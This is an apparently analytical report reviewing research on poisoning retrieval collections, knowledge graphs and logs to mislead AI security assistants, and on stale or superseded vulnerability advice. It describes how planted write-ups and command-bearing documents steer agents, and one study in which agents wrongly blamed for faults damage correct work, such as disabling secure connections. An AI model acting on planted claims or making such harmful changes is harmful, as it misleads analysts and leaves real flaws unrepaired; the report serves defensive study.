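The counting problem is worse when the planted answer is a fix version. Suppose an attacker wants an assistant to report that Log4j 2.15.0 is safe. A good answer would explain that 2.15.0 was an incomplete fix and recommend a later release, but substring matching would record a successful attack because the answer contains "2.15.0". A short version number can also match part of a longer one, as "2.1" does in "2.17.1". Zhao and colleagues warn about the same problem in their instructions to their judge, using "36" and "1936" as the example.

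### Why vulnerability questions may be easy targets

None of these studies asked about software vulnerabilities. What follows is inference from their results and from the way vulnerability records work.

An attacker has to guess what people will ask. Users can phrase a trivia question in many ways, but an analyst asking about a particular vulnerability will usually type its CVE identifier, and there are few useful questions to ask about the flaw: which versions it affects, how severe it is and what fixes it. In keyword search, the identifier can outweigh the rest of the query, so a planted document that contains it should rank well however the analyst words the question. Vector search is less predictable, since it could miss the planted document or return it for a neighbouring identifier. Even without an identifier, the attacker's guess may not have to be exact. When Zou and colleagues had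 GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, five planted documents still succeeded on 87 percent of Natural Questions, down from 97 percent.

CorruptRAG and DenialRAG also require the attacker to know the true answer, because the planted document has to explain it away. For a vulnerability, the attacker can find that answer in a public advisory.

In the first days after a vulnerability is disclosed, there may be only one genuine advisory and a few pages that repeat it. Zou and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often when the attacker controls a larger share of the retrieved passages, and a large share is easier to supply when there is little else to retrieve. What the model learned in training won't help either, because the flaw is newer than the training data.

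The third reason is that security analysts expect revisions. Advisories routinely report that a fix was incomplete and that users need a different release, as Apache's did for Log4j in December 2021, whereas a claim that new records have changed the length of an old television season should arouse suspicion. A genuine corrected advisory states the earlier answer, explains why it no longer holds, gives a recent date and comes from a trusted institution. The planted documents in these studies imitate those features.

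All of these attacks, however, assume that the attacker can get a document into the collection. That is much harder when an assistant searches only the NVD, CVE records and vendors' own advisories than when it searches the open web. The trivia results don't apply to such a restricted assistant unless someone compromises a publisher or an official record repeats a false report. For an old and famous flaw such as the one in Log4j, a planted page also has to displace years of genuine pages from the top results before it reaches the model.

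## Planted write-ups tested on security agents and real CVEs

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park and colleagues planted false write-ups about vulnerabilities in a collection that security agents search, then checked whether the agents acted on them. A write-up is an informal account of how somebody exploited a flaw or solved a practice problem. An agent may use it to decide which weakness to try, which commands to run and which approaches to abandon. Each planted write-up centred on one false claim, usually that something outside the code, such as a browser or a database engine, made the real attack fail. Each took 30 to 60 minutes to write.

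The agent could search 8,651 write-ups by keyword and by vector. Its tasks were 11 real CVEs and 11 hacking-competition challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program. The challenges came from Dreamhack, a Korean site. Few people have written about them in English, so a planted page would compete with few others in a search. Most trials used Claude Opus 4 or Claude Opus 4.6, with some cross-checks on GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

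The study measures the poison adoption rate, the share of cases in which the agent's plan depends on a claim found only in the planted document. It doesn't count cases in which the agent mentions the claim only to reject it, so it avoids the main weakness of substring matching.

### Handing over the write-up or leaving it to be found

In some trials, the researchers gave the agent the false write-up directly, along with the challenge's source code and other files. These trials bypassed the retriever, so they tested only whether the model believed what it read. Both versions of Claude rejected some false claims and accepted others. A few fooled Opus 4 but not Opus 4.6. When an agent accepted a claim, it gave up the correct approach or argued that a real flaw wasn't worth pursuing.

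The cross-checks produced more uniform results. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro adopted the false claim on all nine challenges reported for them, and Claude did so on all five of its own. On four of the nine, the agent dismissed a real flaw. On three it pursued an attack that couldn't work, and on two it identified the right kind of flaw but used faulty logic to exploit it. Dismissing a real flaw is probably the worst outcome for a company using such an agent to test its own systems, because it may then leave the flaw unrepaired.

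In the end-to-end trials, the researchers planted the write-up in a private copy of the collection, and the agent had to find it while searching and using its tools as normal. In the successful attacks, the planted document ranked at or near the top of the results. When an attack failed, the agent had often retrieved the write-up but rejected it. On one challenge, for example, it found code that contradicted the claim. On another, the agent adopted a claim about an external component, which nothing in the files contradicted.

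Park and colleagues got these results after removing correct write-ups from the collection where necessary, so that the planted one had no competition. They call this situation an information monopoly, and the cross-checks also took place under it. An information monopoly is a reasonable model of the first hours after a disclosure, but a poor one for Log4j, which has years of genuine documentation.

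### Eleven real vulnerabilities

The CVE trials used eleven severe flaws, with CVSS scores from 8.8 to 10. Three were well documented, and the other eight came after the model's training cutoff. Each false write-up described a protection that supposedly blocked the attack. The results below are for Opus 4.6.

| Vulnerabilities | False claims adopted |
|---|---|
| Well documented: Jenkins (CVE-2024-23897), Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), Spring4Shell (CVE-2022-22965) | 0 of 3 |
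| After the cutoff: React Server Components, SharePoint, n8n, Oracle E-Business Suite, Windows Server Update Services, OpenSSL, Apache Tika | 7 of 7 |
| After the cutoff: Redis (CVE-2025-49844) | 0 of 1 |

An earlier model had adopted the Redis claim, but Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing specific knowledge of the sandbox in which Redis runs Lua scripts.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between old and new vulnerabilities. Seven adoptions can be distributed among eleven vulnerabilities in 330 ways, and only eight of those leave all three well-documented vulnerabilities without an adoption. If age and fame made no difference, this would happen about 2.4 percent of the time.

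The size of the effect is much less certain. Redis belongs with the new vulnerabilities, so the adoption rate for that group is seven of eight, but the sample is so small that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 47 percent to nearly 100. The paper doesn't report how many runs produced each CVE's result or whether the agent had to retrieve the write-up in these trials.

Opus 4.6 resisted the claims about famous flaws better than the trivia experiments would suggest. In those experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always followed a lone false sentence. The difference could be due to the tasks. A model can answer a trivia question by copying one fact from the text, but an agent planning an attack on Log4j has to work through how the attack operates, which draws on much more of what the model knows. Three vulnerabilities are too few to establish this explanation.

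### What could prove the claim wrong

Park and colleagues explain the pattern with their distinction between claims an agent can check and claims it can't, which they call the Verification Boundary. For a claim c, let S be the files and other material in front of the agent, and let K be what the model learned in training. The level of the claim is then:

- **Code-verifiable**, if S is enough to confirm or refute c.
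- **Knowledge-verifiable**, if S doesn't settle c but K is enough for a reliable judgement.
- **Runtime-dependent**, if neither is enough, typically because c concerns how other software behaves when the system is running.

Suppose an agent is examining Plover, an invented program for sharing recipes. It has Plover's source code but no access to the server.

| Level | False claim about Plover | What the agent could do |
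|---|---|---|
| Code-verifiable | Plover refuses recipe titles longer than 20 characters | Read the code and find that there is no limit |
| Knowledge-verifiable | Nobody can read Plover's saved notes without a key, because it stores them in Base64 | Recall that Base64 is a way of writing data as text and that anyone can decode it |
| Runtime-dependent | Plover's hosting company deletes every picture over 3 MB within a second of upload | Nothing, without testing the server or asking the company |

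The study found that agents almost never adopted code-verifiable claims and almost always adopted runtime-dependent ones. Whether they adopted knowledge-verifiable claims depended on the model. A better model can therefore move a claim from runtime-dependent to knowledge-verifiable, as happened with Redis, but it can't supply facts about a server it has never seen.

### Testing the explanation

The CVE results give this scheme less support than they appear to, because Park and colleagues assigned the levels partly by which claims the model adopted. If Opus 4.6 had accepted the Redis claim, they would presumably have labelled that claim runtime-dependent, and the scheme would have fitted just as well. A fairer test would fix the levels beforehand. For example, an experimenter could ask the model whether the supposed protection exists before showing it the write-up, then use the answer to predict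 whether it will adopt the claim.

One challenge also appears on both sides of the boundary. In the end-to-end trial, the agent rejected a claim about this challenge because local code contradicted it. But the study's mitigation test lists the challenge's false claim about how the SQLite database writes its log as runtime-dependent, and adoption of that claim was 100 percent before the mitigation. Perhaps the agent opened a file in one trial that it ignored in the other. If so, a claim's level depends on where the agent looks as well as on the claim's subject.

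The three famous CVEs are more informative. The false claim about Log4Shell concerned a protection in the Java runtime, and the one about Spring4Shell concerned a similar protection. Both claims resemble the ones that fooled the model about newer software, so their subject alone can't explain why the model rejected them. It probably rejected them because of what it had learned in training. The Redis result also supports this explanation, because the claim stayed the same while the model changed.

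That result also qualifies the finding that models recall few CVE records. Opus 4.6 needed to know how Redis's sandbox works, which it could have learned long before CVE-2025-49844 was disclosed. A memory check can therefore help with a new vulnerability in familiar software if the false claim is about how the software works.

Other experiments suggest that agents may not reliably reject claims they could check in code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were vulnerable, changing only the text around the code. An earlier verdict of "safe" or "vulnerable" shifted the models' judgements by 23.5 percent on average, the wording of the task by 33.2 percent, and the author's supposed seniority by 18.4 percent. In a simulated code-review tool, forged context made a model miss up to 97 percent of the vulnerabilities it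 had previously detected.

The prompt contained everything needed to refute the false reassurance. But finding an unknown flaw is harder than checking a specific claim about a known one. Flaws that required reasoning about the code's meaning were also 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible to it as those with an obvious pattern. Shahriar and colleagues limited each explanation to ten words, which they acknowledge may have constrained the models' reasoning.

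An agent may also never look at the code. Some companies give their agents a knowledge graph, a database that records which functions call which others and which packages a program uses. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) altered a graph with about 42 million entries. In one scenario, they added a function that supposedly cleaned user input but didn't exist in the real code. The agent found it in the graph and concluded that the risk of SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into user input, "appears to be mitigated". When the company's work records didn't mention the function, the agent explained the absence by saying that teams don't record every change.

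Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted the false security information in all 269 valid trials when the prompt directed them to the relevant query. With open-ended prompts, acceptance fell to between 3 and 55 percent. GPT-5.1 never accepted the false information when the researchers pasted it into the prompt, but always did when a tool returned it. Tests that put the text directly in the prompt can therefore underestimate how often the same model accepts false information as an agent.

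This attack requires permission to write to the graph, which is harder to get than an account on a public blog. But in the system Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested, any logged-in user's tools had that permission.

### When nothing nearby can settle the claim

The runtime-dependent level partly reflects how these agents behaved. None of them tried to find the exact version of a component or run it to see what happened. Park and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a test server could check some of the claims they classify as runtime-dependent.

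If no such check is possible, an agent should usually leave things as they are and ask for more evidence. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, do this. Each of its 365 tasks starts from correct work. Then a message or file wrongly identifies that work as the cause of a problem. The facts that would settle the matter are on a system the agent can't reach, but the workspace does contain the reasons for the original decision.

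In one example, a manager blames a website's certificate setting for an error. The agent finds no replacement certificate and recognises that removing the current setting would disable secure connections. It removes the setting anyway, and the secure site goes down. Mao and colleagues measured damage by replaying a fixed set of later events, such as attempts to connect to the site, and counting how many failed.

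MiniMax-M2.7 damaged correct work most often, in 60 percent of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then make a harmful change. Stronger models often damaged the work after finding evidence that supported it. The agents were responding to accusations, frequently from someone with authority, so the results may reflect deference to people as much as trust in documents. Still, they show that an agent may not act on good counter-evidence in its workspace, even after reading it.

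### Two ways to reduce adoption

Park and colleagues tested two mitigations. The first, verification prompting, tells the agent to separate claims it can check against the available material from claims it can't. They tried it on five challenges whose planted claims they classified as runtime-dependent. Adoption fell from 100 percent to zero on four and to about zero on the fifth. The agents marked the planted claims as unverified and went back to a plan based on the source code.

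The agent had that fallback because each challenge came with other evidence. The researchers did not report the same test for the seven new CVEs, where the agent would have had less to fall back on. An analyst who sees a claim labelled as unverified knows to be careful, but still doesn't know whether the protection exists. All the planted claims were false, so the results don't show how often the prompt would make an agent set aside a true report about runtime behaviour.

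Instructions to be careful have failed in other studies. Lai and Huang's Verify prompt, which also told the model to base its decision mainly on the passage, made models more likely to adopt false answers about news events. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that stricter standing instructions had no effect on trust in the altered graph. Shahriar and colleagues could not stop their attack with prompt-based defences, such as telling the model to ignore everything except the code. Verification prompting may work better because it makes the agent sort individual claims by the evidence for them, and because the challenges contained evidence it could use.

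The second mitigation is to retrieve several sources and compare them. Park and colleagues give no figures, but they report that this reduced adoption substantially when a correct document was available and didn't help otherwise. An attacker could also publish several write-ups that agree with one another, which Park and colleagues discuss but did not test.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues measured the effect of a similar approach. Letting agents compare the graph with other tools reduced their trust in the false data from 100 percent to between 0 and 25 percent, depending on the model. The agent again needed an independent source that the attacker hadn't altered. Making the graph read-only for agents prevented this route of attack altogether.

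### Assistants that watch networks

In *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework*, Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta (2025) attacked a retrieval-based threat detection system for internet-connected devices. A conventional classifier first labels suspicious network traffic, for example as port scanning, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services. The system then retrieves a description of that attack type and details of the device to protect. ChatGPT-5 Thinking uses both to explain the traffic and suggest mitigations.

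The researchers replaced the descriptions with slightly reworded ones that kept roughly the same meaning but made a small text classifier mistake one type of attack for another. For the port-scanning description, five substitutions, such as "interfaces" for "ports", were enough to mislead the classifier. After the change, ChatGPT-5 Thinking no longer recommended a tool made specifically to detect port scans and left out some of the configuration code. The human graders lowered their score for that answer from 10 to 8 out of 10.

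Across all attack types, the average human score fell from 9.73 to 8.69 on one collection of network traffic and from 9.67 to 8.43 on the other. Ikbarieh and colleagues call the loss "measurable, albeit limited". The advice became vaguer, but the study doesn't show the assistant giving dangerous advice. One reason may be that the prompt still named the attack correctly. The researchers did the human grading themselves, and the prompt for the model judges placed the original answer first, which could have favoured it.

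*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector with false records that described attacks but were labeled "benign". One or two false records among 2,000 had no measurable effect on the detector, which retrieved five records at a time. Adding false records equal to 30 percent of the collection lowered its average F1 score across traffic types from 0.270 to 0.167.

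This is consistent with the success of single planted documents in other studies. PoisonedRAG's attacker writes each document for a particular question, whereas Apurba and colleagues averaged over 499 queries, and one false record would never affect most of them. The detector was also weak to begin with. A conventional classifier scored 0.678 on the same queries.

The same study tested documents containing commands to the model. Such a document changed the detector's label in 35 to 55 percent of cases when retrieved alone, but in 0.6 to 2.4 percent when retrieved with four clean records. The study's filter, which moves suspicious records down the ranking, did not improve detection when false records were common. At the 30 percent level, the score was 0.154 with the filter and 0.167 without it.

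Attackers may also get text to a network assistant without publishing a false document. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers an attacker who has no login and sends traffic to a public server. The server logs what it receives, and an assistant that later summarises the logs will read the attacker's text.

### Rating severity and writing patches

Reports can mislead a model even when nobody has planted a false fact. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, asked eight older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to rate the severity of 240 reports from bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The vendor and the reporter had already agreed on a CVSS rating for each report. With the best prompt, the models chose the right severity level for 49.6 percent of reports, compared with the 39.2 percent they would have scored by always answering "medium".

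Most of the mistakes were overestimates of severity. Under every prompt, the models overrated at least 45 percent of the reports. When the prompt included an example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Feng and colleagues trace many errors to how reporters write: a report may mention what a flaw could lead to, and the model then scores that possibility as though the reporter had demonstrated it. Reporters have a reason to write this way because their payment usually rises with severity.

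One report showed that a user could change an account's email address without entering a password. A newer model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers reorganised the report to separate the reporter's claims from what the test had shown, the same model scored the flaw 4.2, closer to the NVD's rating. This suggests that a model's general knowledge can be a poor check on severity, because here it led the model to overstate the flaw.

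*Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines the next step, writing the patch, by giving repair agents misleading descriptions of the problem they are meant to fix. Tools that scan code without running it then check the patches for new vulnerabilities, as do language models that receive each patch with its scan results. A patch, unlike a severity rating, is code that someone can inspect and test before installing it.

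## When old knowledge overrides a corrected advisory

The planted write-ups misled agents because their claims were false, but an assistant can also give a wrong answer when the vendor has published the right one. Suppose an analyst asks which Log4j release to install against CVE-2021-44228. The model learned "2.15.0" in training, but Apache's corrected page gives 2.17.0. There are four ways the assistant could still answer 2.15.0.

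### Four ways to get the old answer

| What goes wrong | With Log4j |
|---|---|
| The retriever misses the corrected record | The search returns only the description from 12 December 2021, which gives 2.15.0 as the fix |
| The model answers from memory | The assistant replies "2.15.0" before searching, and the corrected page arrives too late or goes unused |
| Old and new records arrive together | The prompt contains the December description and the corrected page, and the model picks the version it recognises |
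| The corrected page still mentions the old value | The page explains that the fix in 2.15.0 was incomplete, and the model takes the familiar number from that sentence |

If the retriever misses the record, there is no knowledge conflict, because the model never receives the correction. The other three cases are conflicts, although an answer from memory conflicts with a document only once the document is retrieved. The analyst sees the same "2.15.0" in every case and can't tell whether the search or the model caused the error.

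### Pairs of old and new CVE records

*Tug-of-War within A Decade* comes closest to testing this problem on real vulnerabilities. Zhou and colleagues collected CVE records from before and after a change and had a language model summarise the differences. They then tried to improve both the search and the model.

For the search, they kept the text about each CVE together where possible and labelled it with the CVE's identifier. They combined vector search with BM25 keyword search and gave the keyword search three times as much weight, which makes sense because their questions contain the CVE number.

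They changed the model through direct preference optimisation, a training method that uses pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred text came from the updated record and the rejected one from the old record. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(new) / π₀(new)] − β log[π(old) / π₀(old)] )

Here π(new) and π(old) are the probabilities that the model now assigns to the two texts, and π₀ marks the same probabilities before tuning. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Before tuning, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the new text and halving that of the old one reduces the loss to about 0.63.

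The formula contains no date. A pair with 2.15.0 as the old value and 2.16.0 as the new one would teach the model to favour 2.16.0, but that preference would be out of date too once Apache released 2.17.0 a few days later. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) tested other ways of training new facts into a model and found that they worked poorly when facts kept changing. New facts could overwrite earlier updates as well as the model's original knowledge.

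Zhou and colleagues report their results on a scale from 0 to 1. Context recall is the share of claims in the reference answer that the retrieved text supports. Faithfulness is the share of claims in the model's own answer that the retrieved text supports.

| Set-up | Model | Context recall | Answer correctness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | Five untuned models | – | 0.29–0.36 | – |
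| Tuning, no documents | Llama3-8B and Mistral-8B | – | 0.24–0.26 | – |
| Ordinary retrieval | GPT-4o-mini | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Improved retrieval | GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Improved retrieval and tuning | Llama3-8B | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Improved retrieval and tuning | Mistral-8B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Ordinary retrieval did no better than having no documents because it almost never found the right record, so those failures don't show that GPT-4o-mini was overriding corrected records with old knowledge. With better retrieval and no tuning, the same model's correctness rose from 0.28 to 0.83. The tuned systems scored at most 0.05 higher, and because they used different models, even that gain can't be clearly attributed to tuning. Testing an untuned Mistral-8B with the improved retrieval would have isolated the effect of tuning, but the table doesn't include that result.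 Tuning may have improved faithfulness more, though the difference in models complicates that comparison too.

The paper has other apparent inconsistencies. Its introduction lists the main gains as a rise in correctness from 0.49 to 0.76 and in faithfulness from 0.36 to 0.88, but going by the table, the two labels are swapped. The number of record pairs is 1,260 in the introduction and 1,060 in the description of the data. The smaller figure is the number of changed records labeled "high" severity. CVSS uses that label for scores from 7.0 to 8.9 and "critical" for anything higher, so the filter, taken literally, would exclude the Log4j flaw. It's also hard to see how answers could be 83 percent correct when the retrieved text supported less than half of the reference claims.

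A bigger limitation is that the study doesn't count stale-memory errors. The scores measure how well an answer matches a reference, so they don't show whether a wrong answer contains the old value, an invented one or nothing useful. The results are good evidence that a CVE assistant needs to search by identifier, but they provide little evidence about how often a model ignores a corrected record it has received.

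### An old page without the new one

A retriever that misses the corrected record does more harm if it returns the outdated one instead. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For questions that a model answered correctly on its own, they then gave it a short document with the former answer.

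In the main test, the prompt told models to follow the documentation if it conflicted with their training. When given the outdated document, four open models lost between 17 and 91 percent of their correct answers, depending on the model and the subject. The losses were smallest for software, at 17 to 35 percent. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The instruction to follow the documentation caused only part of the effect. In a separate comparison, one Llama model lost 30 percent of its correct answers without the instruction and 66 percent with it, and one Qwen model lost 37 percent without it and 75 percent with it.

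When the document was current, the four open models followed it in 97 to 100 percent of trials. That is encouraging for corrected advisories, but it probably overestimates how often models would follow them. The study focuses on questions the models could already answer, where a current document only confirms what they know. Each document also gave a single recommendation, which is easy to copy, and the software questions were about changes to programming interfaces rather than vulnerabilities.

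Still, the result suggests that an outdated retrieval index is more dangerous than outdated training knowledge. A model that has learned to recommend Log4j 2.17.0 could go back to recommending 2.15.0 if the retriever gives it a page from December 2021.

### Answering without looking

Coding assistants often choose a library version without looking anything up. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to note a version beside each library they used. In 37 to 56 percent of tasks, depending on the model, at least one of those versions had a known CVE. Between 72 and 91 percent of those CVEs were public before the model's training cutoff.

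The models tended to choose old releases. The median version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's cutoff, and Qwen3.5-397B, which had the most recent cutoff, had the longest lag. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learn older releases better because they appear in far more documentation and dependency files. Models could favor Log4j 2.15.0 for the same reason.

The exposure figures may be somewhat too high. The most common vulnerable choice was Django 6.0.1, which was released in January 2026, after most of the models' training cutoffs. When a model named no version, the study filled in the latest release, and some of these filled-in versions may have been counted as vulnerable choices.

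Telling the models to avoid versions with known CVEs made little difference, and the share of tasks with a vulnerable version rose from 50.5 to 54.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Giving the models a list of safer versions cut the share from 46.2 to 10.9 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 50.5 to 15.0 percent for Claude. Some of the remaining cases came from libraries with no clean release, and some from extra libraries that the models added. So models mostly used current information once they had it, at least for a task as simple as copying a version number.

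Sometimes a model has learned the newer fact and still gives the older one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in open models in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. Putting a date before the question recovered the newer fact 61 to 81 percent of the time. An analyst could ask, "As of December 2026, which Log4j release should I install?" Adding a date can't help if the model never saw the correction in training.

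Jeripity Venkata's trivia results suggest that having already said "2.15.0" when the advisory arrives makes the assistant somewhat less likely to change its answer, especially on a famous subject.

### A correct document against a wrong memory

Two studies from 2024 measured how often a model keeps a wrong answer even when given the right one. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each question came with a document that contained either the right answer or an altered one, ranging from slightly wrong to absurd. This let the researchers compare how often the same models kept a wrong answer despite a correct document and how often they adopted a wrong answer from an altered one.

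| Model | Kept a wrong memory when the document was right | Followed a wrong document when memory was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3 | 4.1% | 52.9% |

(The paper's summary measures, "prior bias" and "context bias", are half as large because they average over both situations.)

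Every model was far more likely to accept a wrong document than to reject a right one. But many of the models' wrong answers from memory were probably guesses. GPT-4o, for example, answered only 9 percent of the news questions correctly without a document. A version number that appeared on many web pages in the training data may be harder to override. Wu and colleagues found that models followed the document less often when they assigned a higher probability to their own answer. In the subject where this effect was strongest, a rise of 10 percentage points in that probability reduced document-following by about 4.5 points.

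Models were also less likely to accept values far from their own answers. GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of a psychiatric drug was 20 mg. It accepted the correct 30 mg from one document and a false 45 mg from another, but kept its 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. A new version number rarely differs that much from the old one, so a model will probably accept most corrected fix versions, along with most false ones. Severity scores could be harder to correct. Apache's change from 3.7 to 9.0 was real, but a model might reject the new score because the jump is so large.

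Wu and colleagues also tried to make models accept fewer wrong documents. They compared the probabilities of the model's answers with and without the document, adjusted for the tendency of answers with a document to get higher probabilities, and kept the answer that scored higher. On the table's scale, GPT-4o then followed wrong documents about 21 percent of the time instead of 61. But it kept a wrong memory about 17 percent of the time instead of 4, so it would reject many more corrections.

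Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, used genuine documents rather than altered ones. They first asked each model questions from six existing question sets without showing it the matching documents. They discarded the questions it answered correctly and those where its answer didn't contradict the document, then asked the rest again with the document, which contained the right answer.

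Three open models kept their old answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases. GPT-3.5 did so in 3.5 percent of cases on average, and in 12 percent on one question set. Changing to a different wrong answer was much more common, averaging about 21 percent for both Llama2-7B and Mixtral. Misreading therefore caused more errors than keeping the old answer.

The low rates depend partly on careful grading. When the researchers skipped the filter for genuine contradictions and accepted only answers worded exactly like the reference, Llama2-7B appeared to keep its old answer in 2 to 9 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 to 3.4 percent under the proper method. A grader that marked "version 2.17.0 or later" wrong because the reference was "2.17.0" would similarly overstate how often a model keeps its old answer.

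More recent results are less reassuring. In *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), which covers documents that change over time, models correctly answered 33.9 percent of questions without a document and another 37.0 percent once they had the right one. They got the other 29.2 percent wrong even then. The right document therefore helped with only a little over half of the questions that needed it. Many of the remaining errors concerned dates, so memory isn't necessarily the cause. The study also tested questions that contained a false assumption. Without a document, the models adopted the false value 65 percent of the time. With the correct document in the prompt, they gave the right value 66 percent of the time but pointed out the conflict in only about 26 percent of cases.

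*KARLA* (2026) tested 1,072 questions whose answers the researchers had changed in a database. A system that received the changed entries in its prompt was right 87.3 percent of the time, and some of its errors were answers it had memorised. Because the changes were invented, the test doesn't show how the system would treat a genuine correction.

### Old and new records side by side

A model is more likely to keep a stale answer if one of the retrieved documents supports it. In Xie and colleagues' experiment with general facts, GPT-4 usually kept its learned answer when one passage agreed with it and another didn't. An old advisory could support 2.15.0 in the same way.

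*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that a model often repeated an outdated fact even when the correction was in the same prompt. It was more likely to use the update if the update mentioned the question. This could matter for Log4j when an analyst asks about CVE-2021-44228, because the reason to install 2.17.1 is in the entry for CVE-2021-44832. A model might use the older CVE-2021-44228 entry because it contains the identifier in the question, even though the other entry has better advice.

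Adding dates to the passages did little by itself in Ahmed and colleagues' tests. For 50 of their changes in guidance, they showed four models the same old document twice, setting the current date before the change the first time and after it the second. The models should have switched to the new answer the second time but mostly didn't. When the prompt included the date the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when that date was given in a sentence and in all 50 when it was given in a small table. The smaller models improved less.

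A builder could therefore help the analyst more by labelling the old Log4j notice "superseded on 13 December 2021" than by showing when Apache wrote it. But someone has to supply that label, and it's only as reliable as its source.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking newer documents higher before the model saw them. Each search returned one current document and two outdated ones. When the dates were accurate, this ranking lowered the share of correct answers overturned by outdated text, with reductions of 4.6 to 10 percentage points. When the dates were wrong, the outdated documents could rank higher instead.

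Ranking sources by date can favor outdated advice even when the dates are accurate. The Log4j CVE record was updated in October 2025, so it would rank above the older Apache page that lists 2.17.0, but the record's version field still implies that 2.15.0 is safe. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) kept two revisions of a text and their timestamps the same and found that changing only a separate collection-date field was enough to redirect models' answers. If a crawler downloads a page from December 2021 today, the new collection date could make the old advice look current.

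### Pages that keep the old value

A corrected advisory often has to mention the mistake it corrects. Kortukov and colleagues found that a model is less likely to accept a correction that mentions the model's own wrong answer. In one case, they asked a model who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show. It answered Beyoncé, and it kept that answer after being given a document that named Coldplay as the main act and Beyoncé as a guest.

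Among all the conflicts tested with Llama2-7B, the model's wrong answer appeared in 5 to 28 percent of the documents, depending on the question set. Among the cases where the model kept that answer, it appeared in 32 to 88 percent. The wrong answer's presence in a document raised the chance of keeping it by 4 to 11 percentage points, and by as much as 21 points for GPT-3.5.

Documents that mention the old answer might be harder to read for other reasons, so the researchers also tested adding the old answer after the real document, under the words "Unrelated text". On one question set, this raised the share of cases in which Llama2-7B kept its old answer from 0.4 to 12 percent and lowered its accuracy from 90 to 77 percent. Across all six sets, the share rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points for this model and 4.8 points for its 70-billion-parameter version. Additional training on the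 task reduced the smaller model's increase to 4.3 points, but worked examples in the prompt didn't remove the problem.

The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. Hiding the old answer wherever it appeared in the document reduced how often the models kept it by at most 1.8 points in the open models and 2.9 points in GPT-3.5, and overall accuracy did not improve. Some models switched to another wrong answer, which again suggests that they read the document poorly.

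Kortukov and colleagues then checked how often this happens on real web pages, using questions whose answers change over time. The model's own answer appeared on 23 to 33 percent of the source pages, and 44 to 62 percent of those answers were wrong. Multiplying the two figures for each model shows that 10 to 21 percent of pages contained both the right answer and the model's wrong one. The share should be higher for corrected advisories, because they often explain what has changed. The models in this study are now old, and newer ones are probably much better at telling past values from current ones. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on advisories.

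### Cases from real products

None of the documented cases of actual use from 2025 and 2026 covered here shows an assistant denying that a real CVE or release exists because it appeared after training, or repeating a superseded fix version when the corrected advisory was in its prompt. The closest example is Llama-3-8B's rejection of a correct statement about Firefox, but that model had called every CVE statement false when given no documents, so memory may have played no part.

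Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* describes a model without live data that recommended malicious releases of two JavaScript packages that attackers had compromised, color 5.0.1 and color-string 2.1.1. Both releases came out after the model's training cutoff, so it had probably guessed the next version number rather than remembered an old one. Wang and colleagues saw similar guesses from six of their models, which named a release of the numpy library that came out after their cutoffs. Sonatype sells the kind of live data that the model lacked, so it has an interest in publicising such failures.

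The clearest cases involve withdrawn vulnerabilities. Open WebUI's *AI Summaries of Rejected CVEs* gives two examples from vulnerability databases. BaseFortify's page for CVE-2024-7959 had a "Rejected" badge and the official withdrawal notice, but an AI-generated summary on the same page still explained how attackers could exploit the flaw. On Vulners, an AI-written description of a withdrawn CVE advised organisations to install a patched version that didn't exist. Open WebUI last confirmed the examples in October and August 2026. It isn't a neutral source, because CVE-2024-7959 concerned its own software, but anyone could check the pages.

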